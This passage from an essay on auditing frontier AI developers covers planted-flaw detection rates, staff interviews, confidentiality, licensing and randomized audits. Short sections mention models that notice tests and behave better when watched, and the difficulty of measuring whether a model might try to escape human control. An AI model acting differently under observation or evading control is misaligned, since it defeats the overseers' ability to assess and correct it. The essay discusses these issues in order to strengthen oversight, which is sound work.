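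The reviewers find 14 of the 20 flaws, an estimated detection rate of 70 per cent. With so few flaws, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from 46 to 88 per cent. A process that finds 90 per cent of flaws has only about a 1 per cent chance of finding 14 or fewer out of 20, so the institute can reject the developer's claim. But it can't conclude that the true rate is below 80 per cent, because a process with an 80 per cent rate would find 14 or fewer about one time in five. It also can't be sure that the reviewers find more than half of flaws, since a process that finds exactly half would find 14 or more about 6 per cent of the time.

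The rate also gives a very rough estimate of how many real flaws the review missed. Suppose the review found 35 real flaws. If that is 70 per cent of them, there are 50 in all and it missed 15. Given the confidence interval for the rate, the number missed could be anywhere from about 5 to 42. Even that range assumes real flaws are no harder to find than planted ones, which may not be true because the institute can only plant flaws it has thought of.

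The pattern of misses is more useful. Before the exercise, the institute had divided the flaws into eight that appear in ordinary conversations and twelve that appear when the model works as an agent on long tasks. The reviewers found all eight conversational flaws but only six of the twelve agent flaws. If the type of task made no difference to detection, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance that all six misses were agent flaws.

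The institute then chooses twelve members of the risk staff and interviews them in private, without a company lawyer. It asks each about the last time they advised against something. Between them they describe five occasions when managers overruled them, but the developer's log shows only two. One of the missing cases involves this model. The head of testing had asked for three more weeks to test agent tasks, and a product manager refused because of the release date. The auditor finds an email about this. The reviewers probably missed those six flaws because they ran out of time, and at least one manager knew they needed more.

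The institute tells the developer to give the testers their three weeks, look for real flaws like the ones they missed, and record every decision to overrule them. It does not tell the developer how to redesign its monitor. When the developer reports that it has finished, the institute tests the safeguards with new requests and plants new flaws in the agent tasks.

The institute should announce the pass mark before the test. If it plants 20 flaws and requires reviewers to find 18, a review process that now finds 90 per cent of flaws would fail about one time in three, while one that still finds 70 per cent would pass about 4 per cent of the time. With 40 flaws and a pass mark of 33, the 90 per cent process would fail only 4 per cent of the time and the 70 per cent process would pass about 6 per cent of the time. Once the safeguards pass, the developer could release the model for ordinary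 conversation and hold back the agent features until the review process passes too.

### What each step requires

| Step | Legal power | Staff and access | What stays confidential | What an institute can do by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the claims | To demand the full framework and make the developer clarify it | Two or three auditors; the unredacted text | Security details | Work from the public version and publish a list of claims too vague to test |
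| Trace the evidence | To demand records and punish false ones | Auditors who can read code; test records and version histories | Trade secrets, which auditors read on site | Ask for the records and report any refusal |
| Rerun tests and write new ones | To use the model before release | Engineers and biologists; the model with and without its safeguards | Dangerous requests and answers | Test early if the developer allows it, or test the released model as a customer |
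| Plant flaws | Explicit permission to plant them | Engineers; a separate copy of the system | The list, until the exercise ends | Plant them with the developer's consent, or watch the developer's internal audit do it |
| Interview risk staff | To interview in private and protect those who talk | Experienced interviewers; a full staff list | Names | Speak to volunteers, if the developer waives their duty of secrecy |
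| Require correction | To order changes, fine the developer and delay a release | Lawyers, and auditors for the retest | Flaws that the developer hasn't fixed | Publish whether the developer fixed them, and tell a regulator that has powers |

The institute would need a manageable number of staff. A full audit by ten people over ten weeks takes 100 person-weeks. Doing one full audit and three shorter checks of 20 person-weeks each at each of five developers every year would take 800 person-weeks. That is about 18 people working 44 weeks a year, though some of them would have to be people the developers would also like to hire.

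Confidentiality may be harder. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key to some public models and ran up a bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but an institute that held five developers' secrets would be a more attractive target. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at the developer's offices.

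An institute without legal powers has to negotiate its terms before anyone knows the results. It should ask for at least the right METR had at Anthropic to say when the company had removed important evidence. It should also offer every developer the same contract and publish a list of which developers allowed which steps. A developer that refused to let anyone plant flaws would then have to explain why it refused when its competitors had agreed. Brundage and colleagues also propose that governments require audits when they buy AI, which would give an invited auditor some leverage.

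### Objections particular to AI

A bank can compare its risk figures with its losses every day, but an AI developer has no such record of catastrophes. Even ten years without one would prove little, because a developer with a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe each year would still have a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one for that long. The institute should therefore not put a number on the risk of catastrophe. It can instead report test results, such as reviewers missing six of 20 planted flaws, and let others judge what they imply about the risk.

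Cotra raises a more fundamental objection, which is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to do well on the test. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. An auditor can't verify something that nobody knows how to measure, but she can say so in her report and publish enough evidence for other researchers to debate. She can also check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, which is worth knowing even if the tests are poor.

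Models can also change faster than an institute can audit them. The American proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would require the government's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate models before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. The people and procedures behind a model probably change more slowly than the model does, so an institute can audit those once a year and make a short check of each release. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. In the example, the finding about the safeguards should lapse as soon as the developer alters them.

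Some recent models pick up signs that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Planting flaws avoids part of this problem because it tests whether the reviewers notice flaws, and they don't know which ones are planted. To find faults that the model itself conceals, the institute can compare test results with records of ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. If the two differ a lot, it should trust the records of ordinary use. Agreement between them is limited evidence, since a model may behave everywhere as if it is being tested. Limits on what a model can reach, such as keeping an agent off the internet, are safer because they don't depend on the model's behaviour.

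Most of the people who understand these models work for a handful of companies. Those whom an institute hires bring their friendships and assumptions with them, and may go back for higher pay. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. These would reduce conflicts of interest but make hiring harder. An institute doesn't need to match the developers' expertise in everything, though. Much of the audit in the example consisted of comparing lists, reading emails and asking people what had happened, which an experienced investigator from aviation or banking could do. Governments also employ specialists in biological weapons and cyberattacks who may know more about those dangers than the developer does.

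An institute may find it awkward to audit developers it has advised. If it recommends a certain monitor and the monitor fails, its auditors have a reason to be lenient. To limit this conflict, the institute could publish general advice for all developers, keep its advisers out of the audits, and leave each developer to choose its own remedy. Stopping advice altogether would be worse, because developers would lose useful help, and they may cooperate partly to get it. Where a regulator has legal powers, the institute could supply the evidence and let the regulator decide on the penalty.

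### Limits and licences instead

These objections can also support the simpler conclusion that governments should restrict the most dangerous activities and not rely on developers to manage them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for safety standards for frontier models and discussed licences as a way to enforce them. A developer that needs a licence has to wait until it can persuade the licensing authority that a model is safe, whereas it can release the model despite an auditor's uncertainty if the auditor has no power to block the release.

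Direct limits are also easier to check than a risk system. If a developer must wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, an inspector can look at the computer records to see whether it did, without having to know how dangerous the model is. OpenAI's leaders have proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to prove its safeguards before passing each limit, which amounts to a series of licences.

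A licensing body, however, needs evidence, and without an audit most of it comes from the applicant. If the body can't judge that evidence, it will probably approve nearly every application or almost none. Licences would also protect established companies more than audits would, which strengthens Sacks's complaint. A limit can also be wrong, since sixty days may be far too long for one model and far too short for another.

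The choice between auditing developers' risk systems and restricting developers directly should depend on the hazard. Audits suit the problem of dangerous requests, because an institute can measure how well safeguards block them and watch a developer improve those safeguards. Nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model would try to escape control. For that hazard, a government has better reason to impose a wait or restrict what the model can do, and to relax the rule as the tests improve. It would still need audits to find out whether developers were obeying.

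### Measuring crowding in

Brundage and colleagues expect developers to invest in stronger safeguards earlier if they know an outsider will audit them. They also cite cases where the British and American institutes found problems before a release and the developers fixed them. Those cases show that the models improved, but the developers may have learned only that someone else would look for problems.

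The institute could start by checking how many risk staff the developer has, how senior they are, and how large their budget is. It should leave out people whose main job is to answer the institute's questions, since hiring more of them may not help the developer find more flaws.

A better measure is the share of serious flaws that the developer finds before outsiders do, but it too can mislead, because less outside testing can raise it. Suppose a developer finds 30 flaws first and outsiders find 20, so the developer's share is 60 per cent. If outsiders do half as much work the next year and find only 10, the share rises to 75 per cent even though the developer still found 30. The institute therefore has to keep the amount of outside testing roughly constant or rely on the detection rate for planted flaws, which doesn't depend on what other outsiders do.

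The institute should also count decisions that changed because the developer's own staff objected, and record what the developer gave up each time, since it could otherwise fill the list with trivial changes. Stanton reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay. A delay like that would be evidence of a strong internal risk function if the company's records showed that its risk staff had asked for it before any outsider did.

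The institute still needs something to compare these measures against. It could start auditing developers at different times, in random order, but with only about five of them, one unusual company could determine the result. It would learn more by varying the audits within each company. Suppose it wants to cover four areas: biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and theft of models. In each company, it would randomly choose two areas to audit in the first year and audit the other two in the second. No institute could audit everything at once anyway, so randomizing the order adds little burden. There are six ways to choose two areas from four, which gives 7,776 possible arrangements across five companies. The institute can then calculate how many of these arrangements would have produced a difference at least as large as the one it observed if the audits had no effect.

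At the end of the first year, it plants ten flaws in every area. Suppose reviewers find 75 of the 100 flaws in audited areas and 60 of the 100 in the others. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. In practice the margin would be wider, because one weak team can miss several flaws for the same reason.

A developer might also raise detection of planted flaws in the audited areas by moving its best reviewers there. The institute should therefore plant flaws before the first audits too. If detection then falls in the unaudited areas, the developer has only shifted its effort. If detection rises everywhere, lessons may be spreading between teams, and comparing audited with unaudited areas will understate the benefit of the audits. Planting flaws is itself a kind of check, so the institute should withhold detection rates for unaudited areas until their audits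 begin, but it should tell the developer immediately about any real danger it finds.

In the third year, the institute could stop auditing a few areas, again chosen at random, but keep planting flaws in them. If the reviewers still find as many flaws, the audits have probably given the developer a lasting ability to find them. If they find fewer, the developer was relying on its auditors, as some American banks seem to have relied on the supervisors whose offices later closed.
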